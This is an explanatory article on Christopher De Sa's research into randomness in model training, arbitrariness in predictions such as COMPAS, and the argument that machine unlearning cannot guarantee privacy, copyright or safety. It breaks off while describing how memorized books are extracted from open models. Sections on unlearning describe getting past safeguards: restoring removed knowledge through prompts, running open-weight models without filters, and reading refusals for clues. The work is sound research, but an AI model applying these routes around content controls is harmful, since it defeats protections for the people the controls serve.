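# Christopher De Sa on the limits of machine unlearning

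## De Sa's earlier work on chance and choice in machine learning

Christopher De Sa, a computer scientist at Cornell University, works on machine learning systems and on optimization, the search for settings that make a model's errors as small as possible. He and 36 co-authors wrote *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024). Machine unlearning means removing the effect of chosen training data from an AI model, or keeping chosen content out of its outputs. The paper argues that it is not a general solution for privacy, copyright or safety.

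De Sa received his doctorate in electrical engineering from Stanford in 2017, with Kunle Olukotun as primary advisor and Christopher Ré and Stephen Boyd also advising. AI Institutes' *People Directory Grid* lists him as an associate professor of computer science. His dissertation, *Fast stochastic algorithms for machine learning* (2017), is about speeding up training by tolerating errors. Low-precision training stores numbers in 8 or 16 bits instead of the usual 32 or 64. Asynchronous training lets several processors update one model without waiting for each other. Both add noise, and De Sa proved conditions under which the noise does not harm the final answer. De Sa, Feldman and colleagues (2017) analyzed Buckwild!, which combines the two techniques, in *Understanding and Optimizing Asynchronous Low-Precision Stochastic Gradient Descent*.

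A model is a program whose outputs depend on a large set of numbers, its parameters, which are adjusted during training. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), repeatedly takes a small random batch of examples and changes each parameter slightly in the direction that should reduce the error on that batch. Settings that people fix before training starts, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of these changes, are called hyperparameters. The random choices come from a generator that turns one starting number, the random seed, into a long random-looking sequence. The same seed always gives the same sequence.

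So the model that comes out of training depends on people's choices and on chance. De Sa warned in his dissertation that practitioners cannot always be confident in the results of such noisy methods. He later co-wrote three papers on what goes wrong when people draw conclusions from a single training run, or a single round of tuning, as if it could not have come out differently. His doctoral student A. Feder Cooper led all three and brought them together in a dissertation, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (Cooper, 2024). The papers have between three and nine authors each, so their ideas are not De Sa's alone.

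### The winner depends on where one looks

Researchers who compare two training algorithms usually tune the hyperparameters of each and then compare the best results. Tuning means repeatedly picking a setting, training with it and measuring the result. Trying every setting is impractical, so researchers have to decide which region to search. In grid search they list the values to try, and in random search they choose a distribution to draw them from. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* that this decision, which papers often leave unexplained, can determine which algorithm performs better in the comparison.

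In one of their examples, they trained a small language model on Wikitext-2, a standard text dataset, using two variants of SGD, Nesterov and Heavy Ball. They ran each optimizer ten times on each of two grids of learning rates, 40 runs in all. Nesterov performed better when the grid was 1, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40, but Heavy Ball performed better when it was 10, 20, 30 and 40. The shorter grid is the longer one with five values removed, and anyone short of computing time might remove them without mentioning it.

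Their main example overturns a well-known finding. In 2017 Wilson and colleagues compared optimizers on an image-recognition task (the VGG16 network on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes). They found that plain methods such as SGD and Heavy Ball beat "adaptive" ones such as Adam, which sets a separate step size for each parameter. Cooper and colleagues repeated the experiment and got the same result. But when they also tuned ε, a constant in Adam's formula that people normally leave at 10⁻⁸, Adam's disadvantage disappeared. They had expected this because Adam with a very large ε behaves almost exactly like Heavy Ball. One could object that Adam with ε near 10¹¹ is then effectively Heavy Ball. Cooper and colleagues partly concede this, remarking that a narrower claim, limited to small values of ε, might have held.

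Repeating the runs doesn't protect against this. The authors trained five times at each setting and drew error bars, and the contradiction remained. Statistical tests can account for variation between random seeds on a given grid, but not for doubt about the choice of grid, because nobody draws a grid at random from a known distribution of grids.

Cooper and colleagues therefore turned to logic, and to Descartes, who had imagined an evil demon trying to deceive him. Their demon tries to convince a reader of a claim about two algorithms. It can run as many hyperparameter searches as it likes, with any grids and seeds, and show the reader only the logs that suit it. It cannot invent a run or rig the random number generator, so every log the reader sees is genuine and reproducible. The demon is a worst case of something that usually happens innocently, as when a researcher short of time uses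 a default grid.

Let p be a claim such as "SGD beats Adam", and write Bp for "the reader concludes p". Write ◇ₜp for "the demon has a strategy that brings p about with probability 1, in an expected running time of at most t". A way of drawing conclusions is *t*-non-deceptive if, for every p,

¬(◇ₜBp ∧ ◇ₜB¬p).

In words, there is no claim for which the demon has, within its budget, both a sure way to make the reader accept it and a sure way to make the reader accept its opposite. Requiring probability 1 is reasonable because a demon that succeeds only occasionally can rerun its searches until it succeeds. The budget matters because these reruns take time, and a demon with unlimited time wouldn't model anything real.

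A sufficiently skeptical reader can always satisfy the condition. The recipe is to conclude p only if the logs support p and the demon could not, within time t, have produced logs supporting not-p. The proof that this works takes a few lines, but nobody may be able to check the second half in practice. So the paper also proves a defense that a researcher could run. Do a random search of K × R trials, split it into R groups of K, draw a conclusion from each group separately, and accept only what all R groups support. The proof assumes that the demon's choice of distribution has limited leverage: no set of hyperparameters may be more than e^γ times as likely under one permitted distribution as under another. Then it is enough to take

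R ≥ √(t · e^(γK) / K).

The attraction is the square root. If the demon's budget grows a hundredfold, an honest researcher needs only ten times as many trials. The price is in the factor e^(γK), which climbs quickly with the size of the groups. With γ at 0.5, going from groups of 10 trials to groups of 20 makes the required R almost nine times as large. (The printed proof also contains a slip. It relies on 1/(1+x) ≤ e^(−x), which is false for positive x. Putting e^(−x/2) in its place repairs the argument and raises R by a factor of √2, so the square root survives.)

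The theorem guarantees consistency but not that the conclusion is true, as the paper states plainly. A reader who never concludes anything would pass the test.

Their own trial of the method came close to that outcome. They ran 200 random-search trials for each optimizer on the image task. For efficiency, they loosened the rule by drawing eleven logs and taking the majority conclusion, and they repeated this 10,000 times. The majority concluded that SGD beats Adam in 21.3% of the draws and that it does not in 78.8%. A reader who requires 75% agreement would conclude that SGD does not beat Adam, while one who requires 80% would conclude nothing. The logs also show how misleading a single run can be. Some Heavy Ball runs finished at 10% accuracy, the same as random guessing among ten classes, and others at around 92%.

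### Runs that differ when nobody changed anything

Training a model twice with the same hyperparameters, data and seed often produces different results. Cooper, Frankle and De Sa (2022), in *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code*, separated two ideas that legal writing on the subject had conflated. A process is non-deterministic if it can give different outputs for the same inputs. Stochasticity is non-determinism that one can reason about with probability theory. Drawing a random batch of training examples is stochastic, because the chances are known.

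Their example of the remainder is PyTorch, a software library for training models. To save time, PyTorch decides how to carry out the computation while the program is running, and those decisions can vary between runs. Because computers round sums, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the difference can grow over thousands of training steps. The algorithm specifies no probability distribution for this variation. One can still apply probability theory to it, but the conclusions aren't guaranteed to be sound.

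The effect is not always small. In a study the paper cites, Qian and colleagues found that measures of fairness between groups of people differed by up to 12.6% across training runs that were nominally identical, even in their random seed.

Cooper and colleagues concluded that the law should consider the range of models a training procedure could produce, as well as the one it did produce. Suppose a lender trains many credit-scoring models with the same code and uses each one to score the same two applicants. Each applicant then has a range of scores, and the ranges may overlap, with some models telling the two people apart and others not. An error rate calculated for one model would not show this disagreement, and nobody can say which models are right because there is no true credit score to check them against.

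The paper more broadly challenges the phrase "code is law", which scholars of internet law use to express the idea that software governs conduct much as legal rules do. The idea suits programs made of if/then rules, which always do the same thing when a stated condition holds. A programmer who writes training code does not write such a rule about loan applicants. The rule emerges from running the code, and another run might have produced a different one. De Sa and his coauthors allow that the slogan might extend to stochastic programs, since probability theory describes their range of behavior, but they see no way to extend it to other kinds of non-determinism. They add that legal rules come with justifications and a record of past application, whereas people can see every input and output of a trained model and still not know how it gets from one to the other.

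This argument is stronger against training code than against a finished model. Creel and Hellman, in earlier work on arbitrary algorithms, had written that an algorithm gives the same result when run on the same inputs, and Cooper and colleagues agree that this is true of a particular model once training is over. A bank that deploys one model does apply a fixed rule, even if that rule was chosen partly by chance. PyTorch's deterministic mode can also remove some of the remaining non-determinism, but it runs significantly slower, which not every developer can accept. The point about training still holds, and De Sa and co-authors later applied it to arguments about causation in copyright cases.

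### People on whom the models split

If another run could have produced a different rule, it matters how many people would have received a different answer. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) tried to count these people in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, which studies yes-or-no predictions about people. Their main example is COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants that researchers use to predict who will reoffend. Such predictions can inform bail decisions.

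Their measure is self-consistency: the probability that two models from the same learning process, trained on different samples, agree on a given case. To estimate it they resampled the training data B times, trained a model on each resample, and counted how many models predicted one outcome (B₀) and how many the other (B₁). There are B(B−1) ordered ways to pick two different models, and 2B₀B₁ of those pairs disagree, so the estimate is

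1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B−1)).

If 100 models split 50 to 50 over a defendant, the formula gives 1 − 5,000/9,900, or 0.495. If they split 90 to 10, it gives 1 − 1,800/9,900, or 0.818, and if they all agree, it gives 1. The minimum is near one half because two coin tosses agree half the time. The formula does not use the true outcome. This is useful when the recorded outcomes are suspect, but it also means that all 100 models can be wrong about a defendant and still be perfectly self-consistent.

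The researchers trained 101 random forests (models that pool many decision trees) on COMPAS and repeated this over ten different splits of the data into training and test sets. About half of the test cases had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means that at least 19 of the 101 models predicted a different outcome from the majority. For nearly a quarter of the cases, self-consistency was effectively 0.5, so the prediction depended on which model was picked. Cooper's dissertation puts that share at roughly 20%. The pattern hardly changed across the ten splits, and Cooper described these predictions as "predictably and consistently arbitrary".

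The models were almost equally consistent across racial groups in COMPAS, but in Old Adult, another common benchmark, they were noticeably less consistent about men than about women.

The remedy extends bagging, an established technique that trains many models on resampled data and takes their majority vote. When the models split 51 to 50, the majority vote is still arbitrary, so Cooper and colleagues added a rule that the method makes no prediction if self-consistency falls below a chosen threshold. At their threshold of 0.75, with 101 models, the method abstains if at least 15 models disagree with the majority. On the Old Adult dataset, the error rate was close to 40% on the cases where it abstained. Single models were wrong on 17% of all cases, while the new method was wrong on 8% of the cases where it made a prediction.

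With random forests on COMPAS, however, the rule abstains on almost half of all defendants, and somebody has to decide about them by other means. A variant that bags before applying the threshold abstains less often, but its error on the cases it accepts in Old Adult rises to 14%. The authors leave it to whoever knows the setting to balance abstention against error.

They had meant to study arbitrariness, but their most provocative finding was about fairness, in the sense of equal error rates between groups. Most of the benchmarks were close to fair even without techniques to make them fairer. On COMPAS, with logistic regression, a simple statistical model, the average rate of wrongly predicting that someone would reoffend was 14.7% for non-white defendants and 12.6% for white ones. Much of the literature reports far larger gaps. Their explanation is that earlier studies usually trained only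 a handful of models, that individual models differ widely in their error rates for each group, and that most of the apparent unfairness disappears when error rates are averaged over many models.

Small datasets could have been the cause, so they also prepared a large one from US mortgage records. On 244,107 New York records from 2017, the gap in the rate of missed approvals between Hispanic or Latino applicants and others averaged 0.7 percentage points. Abstaining lowered the rate for both groups but widened the gap to 1.1 points, or 2.2 in the variant. Old Adult was one of two exceptions to the general finding, with an average gap of 6.3 points between men and women.

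The result is stronger as criticism of a research method than as reassurance to the people a model judges. A court or bank may use a single model, and Cooper and colleagues point out that its gap need not match the average. They also say they have not shown that worries about unfair models are unfounded. Their evidence covers one family of definitions on benchmark data, and when their method abstains, they calculate the gap only for people who received a prediction.

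A different objection is that arbitrariness itself may not be the right concern. Creel and Hellman hold that an arbitrary decision is not inherently wrong. As Cooper and colleagues summarize their view, the wrong arises when the arbitrariness is systematic and excludes one person from a significant number of important opportunities. On that account, a defendant on whom 101 models split almost evenly suffers no special injustice from one unlucky draw, but would if every court used the same model. Self-consistency cannot distinguish these two situations because it describes only how a learning process behaves, not how many institutions use the resulting model.

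## The argument that unlearning cannot do what policy asks of it

De Sa's papers with Cooper on chance in training treat a model as something that could have come out differently. Unlearning raises the related question of whether a developer can turn a trained model into the one that training would have produced without some of the data.

Machine unlearning is older than today's language models. In 2001 Gert Cauwenberghs and Tomaso Poggio described "decremental learning", a way to remove single examples from a support vector machine, a classifier much simpler than a language model. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang wrote of "machine unlearning" in 2015, and the right to erasure in European privacy law gave developers a practical reason to want it. When models began to generate text and images, researchers extended the term to also cover keeping unwanted content out of a model's output. De Sa and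 co-authors counted 810 papers on unlearning on the preprint server arXiv, 428 of which appeared in 2024.

Their own paper grew out of GenLaw, a series of workshops on generative AI and law. De Sa co-wrote the report on the first workshop, in 2023. Conversations among the organizers of a later meeting in Washington started the unlearning project, which Cooper and Katherine Lee led. Its authors include law professors such as Pamela Samuelson and Mark Lemley, as well as people who build unlearning methods. The version of December 2024 had 35 authors and described four "mismatches" between what people want from unlearning and what the methods can do. The revision of October 2025 has 37 authors and five mismatches. Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) published the paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in the track for position papers, which argue for a view and need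 not report experiments.

### Removing data from a model

Deleting a customer from a database is easy because the record sits in a known place and the other records stay as they were. A trained model has no such place for each example, since every SGD batch changes parameters across the model. Subtracting one example's contribution afterwards would not undo its influence, because every later step started from parameters that the example had helped to determine. But a developer can search the training dataset and delete from it before training begins, as with a database.

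That is why the standard method of removal is to delete the unwanted examples and train a new model from scratch. This guarantees that those examples had no influence on the new parameters, because the new model was not trained on them. But few developers would retrain a large model for one deletion request, because training takes so much computation. *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) puts the training of Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, at about 1.7 million processor-hours, or roughly ten weeks on a thousand processors.

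Retraining also does not lead to a single answer, for the reasons that De Sa's earlier papers describe. The formal definition takes account of this. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, write D for the training data, F for the part to forget, and Θ_D for a model trained on D. Unlearning is exact if

ℒ(Unlearn(Θ_D, F)) = ℒ(Θ_{D∖F}),

where ℒ stands for the distribution over all the models that chance could have produced. The unlearned model need not equal any particular retrained one, but its chances of having any given set of parameters must be the same as if the developer had retrained.

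Structural removal gives the same guarantee for less work. In SISA, the best-known scheme, a developer divides the data into parts, trains a separate model on each, saves checkpoints along the way and combines the models' predictions. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the model that used it, starting from the last checkpoint before the example entered training. With 20 equal parts, a single deletion means repeating at most a twentieth of the original training. But the developer has to choose this arrangement before training, so nobody can apply it afterwards to a model such as Llama 3. SISA also saves little when a deletion request covers data in every part. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, still calls the overhead prohibitive for large language models.

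Other methods settle for an approximation. They adjust the existing parameters until the result is statistically close to a retrained model. A common way to define "close" borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation reveals about any one person's data. For every set S of possible models, it requires

Pr[unlearned model ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model ∈ S] + δ,

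and the same with the two models exchanged. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, no property of the model can be more than about 10.5% likelier after unlearning than after retraining. This is a guarantee about probabilities, and it depends on the assumptions of the proof. When a real network breaks those assumptions the method may still work tolerably well, but the guarantee is gone.

### Keeping content out of the outputs

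Most unlearning methods for generative models instead try to suppress content, some by altering the trained model. A developer can run training in reverse on unwanted text to make it less probable, overwrite one fact with another, scramble the model's internal signals on a sensitive topic, or train the model to answer "I don't know". Yoon and colleagues sort the literature along these lines and point out that none of the techniques generally yields a model indistinguishable from a retrained one. The techniques also do not guarantee that the content will never appear, because nobody can reliably trace which parameters produce which outputs.

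Filters do not change the model. If a user asks for the molecular formula of the smallpox virus, the model may generate it and an output filter may then withhold it. An input filter would block the question before it reached the model. Developers can also add instructions to every prompt telling the model what to avoid. All of these methods sometimes fail, partly because the filters are often machine learning models themselves. They are also separate from the model, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them.

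Suppression takes far less computation than retraining, and it can target content that was never in the training data. De Sa and his co-authors say that suppression arguably has nothing to do with unlearning and looks more like alignment, the training that makes a model behave as its developers intend.

### What there is to unlearn

The paper distinguishes three kinds of target. Observed information is data explicitly presented to the model in training, such as the sentence "Susan's phone number is 555-123-4567", or just the number in it. Latent information is what a model can derive from patterns in its training data without having been shown it. If one training text says that Carlos is going to Susan's house on Thursday and another says that Susan lives in Philadelphia, the model may be able to infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday. Higher-order concepts are complex combinations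 of observed and latent information that amount to knowledge or skills, such as Spiderman, Cubism and mathematical reasoning.

The authors concede that the distinction between latent information and higher-order concepts is somewhat arbitrary, and they do not try to define it. Their argument depends only on distinguishing observed information from the other two, because observed information is all a developer can find in a dataset and delete. Deleting it may also weaken related concepts in the model, but researchers do not understand the relationship well enough to predict by how much.

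### The five mismatches

Suppressing a model's outputs is not a substitute for removing information from the model. Even a perfect filter leaves the parameters unchanged, and a model trained to refuse may still contain the information it was trained to withhold. If a rule requires that certain data never enter training, controlling the outputs cannot satisfy it.

Removal does not ensure suppression either. Suppose a developer deletes every text containing Susan's phone number and retrains. The new model has still seen thousands of other phone numbers and can produce numbers of the same form, possibly hers. Spiderman is a harder case. A developer might remove every copyrighted picture of him in the dataset and still have photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween, from which an image model could learn enough to draw him. If the developer also removed comic books, spiders, the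 colors red and blue and the human figure, the model would probably fail to draw Spiderman, along with many things nobody had asked it to forget. Retraining does not determine how much to delete, because somebody has to decide that before it starts.

The paper next distinguishes a model from its outputs. Most researchers judge unlearning by prompting the model and reading its answers, which depend on the prompt as well as the parameters. In the paper's example, a developer deletes the records of one person, p₀, and retrains the model from scratch, but keeps the records of similar people, p₁ to pₙ. A user then enters facts about p₀ that may well be public, such as an address and demographic details, and asks about p₀'s health. The model combines these facts with patterns it learned from the other people's records and infers a sensitive condition, even though all of p₀'s data was removed from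 the training data. Deleting the other people's records too would prevent the inference, but those people never asked for deletion, and the model is meant to generalize from some people to others. The inference might be wrong, but the authors note that even a false inference about someone's health can violate that person's privacy.

They relate this case to "ununlearning", a term from Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*. Language models can pick up a new task or concept from the prompt alone, an ability called in-context learning. A user can therefore hand back what the developer took out. If M is the original model, X̂ the unwanted knowledge and M̂ the model after unlearning, the claim is that

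M̂(prompt + X̂) ≈ M(X̂)

for some suitable prompt. Their illustration builds animals out of features. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a cat that is big and striped, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. A developer who removes the tiger completely has to leave "big" and "striped" in place or lose the zebra as well. A user then explains that there is such a thing as a big striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. Since this works even on a model that never met a tiger in training, better unlearning methods would not help.

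Shumailov and colleagues argue this without an experiment to measure how well it works. Five of the nine also co-wrote the paper with De Sa, so their argument is not independent support. Shumailov and colleagues also explicitly leave privacy aside. The user who reintroduces the tiger already knows what a tiger is and gains only the model's reasoning about it, whereas the user asking about p₀ does not know the diagnosis and gains a guess at it. The health example therefore shows a loss of privacy that the tiger example does not, although that loss depends on how much similar people's records reveal.

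A harmless output can serve a harmful purpose, and unlearning can change only the model's parameters and outputs, not how people use them. The paper compares this with risk scores in criminal justice, the setting of De Sa's earlier work on COMPAS. Changing the model that scores defendants does not determine whether a magistrate who relies on a score will grant or refuse bail.

The fifth mismatch, new in 2025, is that unlearning has side effects. The most obvious is overbroad deletion, as in the Spiderman case, and researchers routinely test whether a model has become worse at unrelated tasks. Other side effects are less visible. A filter that blocks somebody's personal data needs some record of that data. Yoon and colleagues warn that a model that has lost the evidence for an answer may invent a plausible one. Shumailov and colleagues observe that when a model refuses to give one particular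 chemical recipe, a malicious user can learn from the refusal which recipe is worth looking for.

### What follows from the definitions, and what is a forecast

The first four of these claims follow from the definitions and hardly need evidence. A filter does not change a model's parameters, deleting examples does not determine what a model infers from the rest, and no change to a model controls the people who use it. The authors call some of this obvious. But only testing can show how large the side effects of a given method are.

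The definitions establish only that removal does not guarantee suppression. Someone who knew Susan's area code and guessed the rest of her number at random would be right once in ten million tries, and a regulator could reasonably ignore a retrained model that did no better. An image model that has learned from costume photographs is presumably much more likely to draw a recognizable Spiderman. Both count equally as failures to ensure suppression, so a regulator cannot tell from the mismatch alone which one to worry about. The paper allows for this by acknowledging that removal can make unwanted outputs less likely, and by recommending that judges and policymakers look for reasonable best efforts instead of perfect results.

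The paper also predicts that technical solutions for unlearning are unlikely to "improve significantly anytime soon". This prediction rests on current conditions rather than on a definition. Removal at scale takes a lot of resources, and people know little about how particular data give rise to particular concepts, but both could change. The prediction is hard to refute because it gives no date or measure of improvement.

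One development does count against it to some extent. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) continued training existing language models while logging the examples, random seed and learning rate of every small batch. To delete examples, the system returns to the last checkpoint before the first of them and replays the log with zero-weight blanks in their place. After a random 5% deletion on Pythia 2.8B, all 2,775,208,960 parameters matched, to the last bit, those from a separate run in which the deleted examples had never counted. This is exact removal in a model with billions of parameters, though still a small one by current standards.

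Developers must have kept the log and a suitable checkpoint from the start, so the method cannot be used on models that already exist, and it can remove only examples from the logged stretch of training. The experiments ran on single processors with fixed software because of the kind of non-determinism that Cooper, Frankle and De Sa had described. Whether the method matches retraining also depends on how the retraining is done. When Abdullah X closed the gaps and packed the remaining examples into new batches, the parameters were different in all four tests on a smaller model. The method may also save little computation. If 400 unwanted examples are scattered at random among 4,000, the first should appear at about the tenth place, and the system has to replay almost everything after it.

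Suppression may have better prospects. The post *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* argues for distillation, in which a new model learns from an older one's outputs, as a safety measure that also suits developers' economic interests. Even if distillation works well, it does not offer the guarantee that retraining does, because the older model trained on the unwanted data. The prediction has held up so far for large models already in use, but it looks weaker for developers willing to plan for deletion before they train.

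### The objection that unlearning never promised this

There seem to be no public reviews of the paper and no replies specifically to it. The closest is the position paper by Yoon and colleagues, who want to reserve the word "unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely specified set of data. On their account, a retrained model that still gives the old answer has not failed, because a correctly unlearned model should know a fact that also appears elsewhere in data the developer may use. They cite De Sa and co-authors' observation that such similarities persist, but treat it as irrelevant to whether unlearning succeeded. On this view, the failure to ensure suppression is not a defect of unlearning, because suppression is a different task.

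De Sa and co-authors say that retraining does not apply directly to higher-order concepts, since nobody can list the data behind them. Yoon and colleagues also reply, in effect, that no such list is needed, because comparison with a retrained model shows what should happen to a skill without anyone having to define it first. Suppose a company trained its model on another company's mathematical solutions without permission and later has to unlearn them. If a model retrained without the solutions would be worse at mathematics in general, the unlearned model should be worse too. A model that merely refuses to answer the original problems has not unlearned anything.

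This is right as a point about how to test removal, and the paper would be clearer if it had made it. But it does not answer the paper's criticism of the policy claims. The paper disputes the belief that one technique can both remove data from a model and control what the model then produces. Researchers and organizations have held that belief, whatever they should have called it. A stricter vocabulary would make the mistake harder to make, but a model that had correctly unlearned p₀'s medical records could still guess the diagnosis.

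## Unlearning under privacy and copyright law

Much of the practical interest in unlearning comes from Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*. It lets people require an organization to erase personal data about them "without undue delay" if, for example, the organization no longer needs the data, processed it unlawfully, or relied on consent that the person has since withdrawn. The right has exceptions, including for freedom of expression, legal obligations and public health, according to *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, guidance from Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

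### Whether erasure reaches the model

Article 17 does not mention trained models, but machine learning researchers often read it as covering them. The survey *SoK* (2025), for instance, presents it as one of several provisions that create a growing need for unlearning. Cooper, De Sa and colleagues point out in their unlearning paper that this reading is far from settled. They consider it extreme to delete a whole model at one person's request, since the model also learned from the data of thousands of others.

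Whether a developer must change a model after a deletion request depends largely on whether its parameters contain personal data about the person who asks. If they hold only general patterns, the developer could delete the person's records from the training dataset and leave the model alone. If someone can extract a record from the parameters, that copy should arguably count as much as one on a disk. Models memorize only some training texts, so the answer may differ from person to person.

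Developers can avoid part of the problem by keeping personal data out of training. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, recommends this for data gathered from the web. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public consultation, advise developers to set precise criteria for what they collect and to skip websites that clearly object. They also advise filtering the collected data and, where feasible, anonymizing it or replacing it with synthetic data.

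### Deleting, hiding and guessing

A person who invokes a privacy right may want a developer to delete training data, to keep personal data out of a model's outputs, or to stop the model from inferring things about them. Cooper and colleagues treat these as separate goals that need different methods.

To delete data, the developer can retrain the model from scratch or use a structural method such as SISA. This may be all the law requires if the complaint is that the person never consented. An output filter would not resolve that complaint.

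Finding the data is difficult. A company can look up a customer's account, but nobody sorts a scraped dataset by the people it describes. Suppose a woman asks a developer to delete the pictures of her from an image model's training data. Portraits clearly count, but it is less clear whether family photographs do, or street scenes in which she walks past in the background. The software that searches for her face will also miss some pictures. California gives businesses only weeks, or a few months at most, to respond to a deletion request, and retraining a large model can take as long. Developers could handle many requests in one retraining run, but they would have to retrain again as new requests arrived.

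Filters, or further training that changes the model's answers, can be used to keep personal data out of the outputs. A precedent exists for accepting such measures without deletion. In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered how widely Google had to remove links from the results of searches for a person's name. The court required Google to remove the links from its versions for EU member states, but not from every version worldwide. Where necessary, Google also had to take measures that "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" people in those states from reaching the links through such a search. Google did not necessarily have to delete the information from its underlying storage.

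Removing a search result is an imperfect analogy for unlearning in a language model. A search company can remove a known link, but a model can express the same fact in many ways. A search company also keeps control of its service, while the publisher of an open-weight model can't control copies that others have downloaded.

Cooper and colleagues expect that regulators would judge suppression by how hard it is to extract the information afterwards. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, reports a test of this kind. It used 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. The authors were invented, so a model could know about them only from this material. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on all 4,000 pairs and then applied six unlearning methods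 to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Two methods changed only what the model received with each question, and the other four changed the model itself.

The standard measure, Forget Quality, runs from 0 to 1 and compares the model's behavior on the forgotten authors with that of a model trained only on the other authors. With two authors to forget, the four methods that changed the model scored between 0.765 and 0.999. The other two methods scored 0.266 and 0.405, and their scores fell almost to zero with 20 authors.

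The researchers then asked the four better models the same 40 questions about the two forgotten authors, reworded or reframed in eight styles. A second model kept revising the questions that failed, and a third scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how much of the true answer it revealed. Any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery. The recovery rate was 72.8% to 84.3%, depending on the unlearning method, against 87.5% for a model that had unlearned nothing. SimNPO, the method with the near-perfect 0.999, had a rate of 74.7%. Plain questions translated into seven other languages recovered only about 3%, though by a different measure.

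These figures probably overstate how much the models still knew. One unlearned model correctly stated that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone could guess from the name. When one of the researchers checked ten answers by hand, three of the automatic verdicts were wrong. Two of the three were invented answers scored as recoveries, including one that turned a florist and a game developer into an architect and a journalist. Gupta and colleagues give no recovery rate for a model that was not trained on the authors. If such a model also reached 70%, the unlearning would have worked much better than it appears. Guessing cannot explain every recovery, though, because some models repeated whole sentences of the training answers word for word. The researchers also caution that they tested a single small model and that real personal data may behave differently.

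Inferences are even harder to control. California's regulators treat a model's guess about a customer's health as personal information when a business uses it to build a profile. A company can delete a stored guess like any other record, but, as with p₀'s diagnosis, the model can make the same guess again even after exact removal. Only suppression can address that, and a filter needs a record of what it blocks. Facebook ran into this problem when it asked users to upload intimate pictures of themselves so that it could recognize and block copies.

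### Why no program can test for infringement

United States copyright law protects original expression, such as a particular drawing or paragraph, but not the ideas or facts in it. A new work can infringe without being an exact copy if its expression is "substantially similar" to that of the original. Courts decide this with subjective tests that do not transfer easily from one kind of work to another. Copying a color scheme may be a problem with one picture and not with another. A filter trained to block images close to one drawing of Mickey Mouse could therefore fail to block a different drawing of the character.

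Even a substantially similar copy may be lawful as fair use. Judges consider, among other things, whether the new work has a different purpose and whether it harms the market for the original. The same picture of Spider-Man might be lawful in a parody but infringe copyright when printed on a T-shirt. The system that generates the picture usually has no information about how it will be used, so even a perfect measure of visual similarity would not determine whether it infringes. Deleting the original from the training data is also too broad a remedy, because it may prevent lawful uses along with unlawful ones.

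US courts have not settled the separate question of whether training itself is fair use. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported that the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* found that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the legal research company Ross Intelligence in September 2026. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the judges stressed that the case was not about generative AI.

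CommonCanvas, an image generator, shows that deleting training data may achieve little. Its developers trained it only on images with Creative Commons licenses, which let others reuse them. The dataset has no unlicensed, in-copyright pictures of Mickey Mouse, so the model resembles one retrained after deleting them all. But the dataset does include people's own photographs, some from places such as Disney World, and Mickey appears in a few. Given the prompt "Mickey Mouse", CommonCanvas produces a recognizable Mickey. Cooper and colleagues say the result could count as substantially similar, though no court has ruled on it.

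The dataset always contained Disney's expression, since a photographer can license a photograph but not the character in it. This makes the practical problem worse, because a developer who wanted to remove the character completely would have to find every costume, toy and mural of it in millions of snapshots.

### Why retraining cannot settle who copied

Copyright law allows people to create the same expression independently. A company accused of copying an artist's picture might therefore retrain its model without the picture, show that the new model still produces something similar, and argue that the picture was not the cause. Cooper and colleagues call this reasoning tempting but incorrect, because the retrained model may have learned the artist's expression from copies of the picture, or works based on it, that remained in the training data.

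The artist could argue the opposite, that the similar output disappears when the model is retrained without the picture. The paper describes this argument as somewhat more convincing but still flawed. Training is non-deterministic, as De Sa and Cooper argued in 2022, so the output might have disappeared in the second run even if the picture had been included.

Repeating the training could reduce this second problem. If 100 models trained with the picture produced the similar image 60 times, and 100 trained without it produced it 5 times, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference. This would follow the 2022 paper's advice to look at the range of models that a procedure can produce. But it would require training a large model 200 times for one lawsuit, and it would not address copies of the picture that remain in the data.

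### Whole books in the parameters

De Sa also contributed technical feedback and comments on the figures to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025), a study of how much of particular books one can get out of published models. The study tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. Both sides in copyright lawsuits tend to simplify. Authors describe a model as a giant copying machine, while companies say it holds only statistical correlations.

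The method goes through each book ten characters at a time, taking a passage of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) at each step. It gives the model the first 50 tokens and calculates the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50. If those are t₁ to t₅₀, the probability is

p = Pr(t₁ | opening) × Pr(t₂ | opening, t₁) × … × Pr(t₅₀ | opening, t₁, …, t₄₉).

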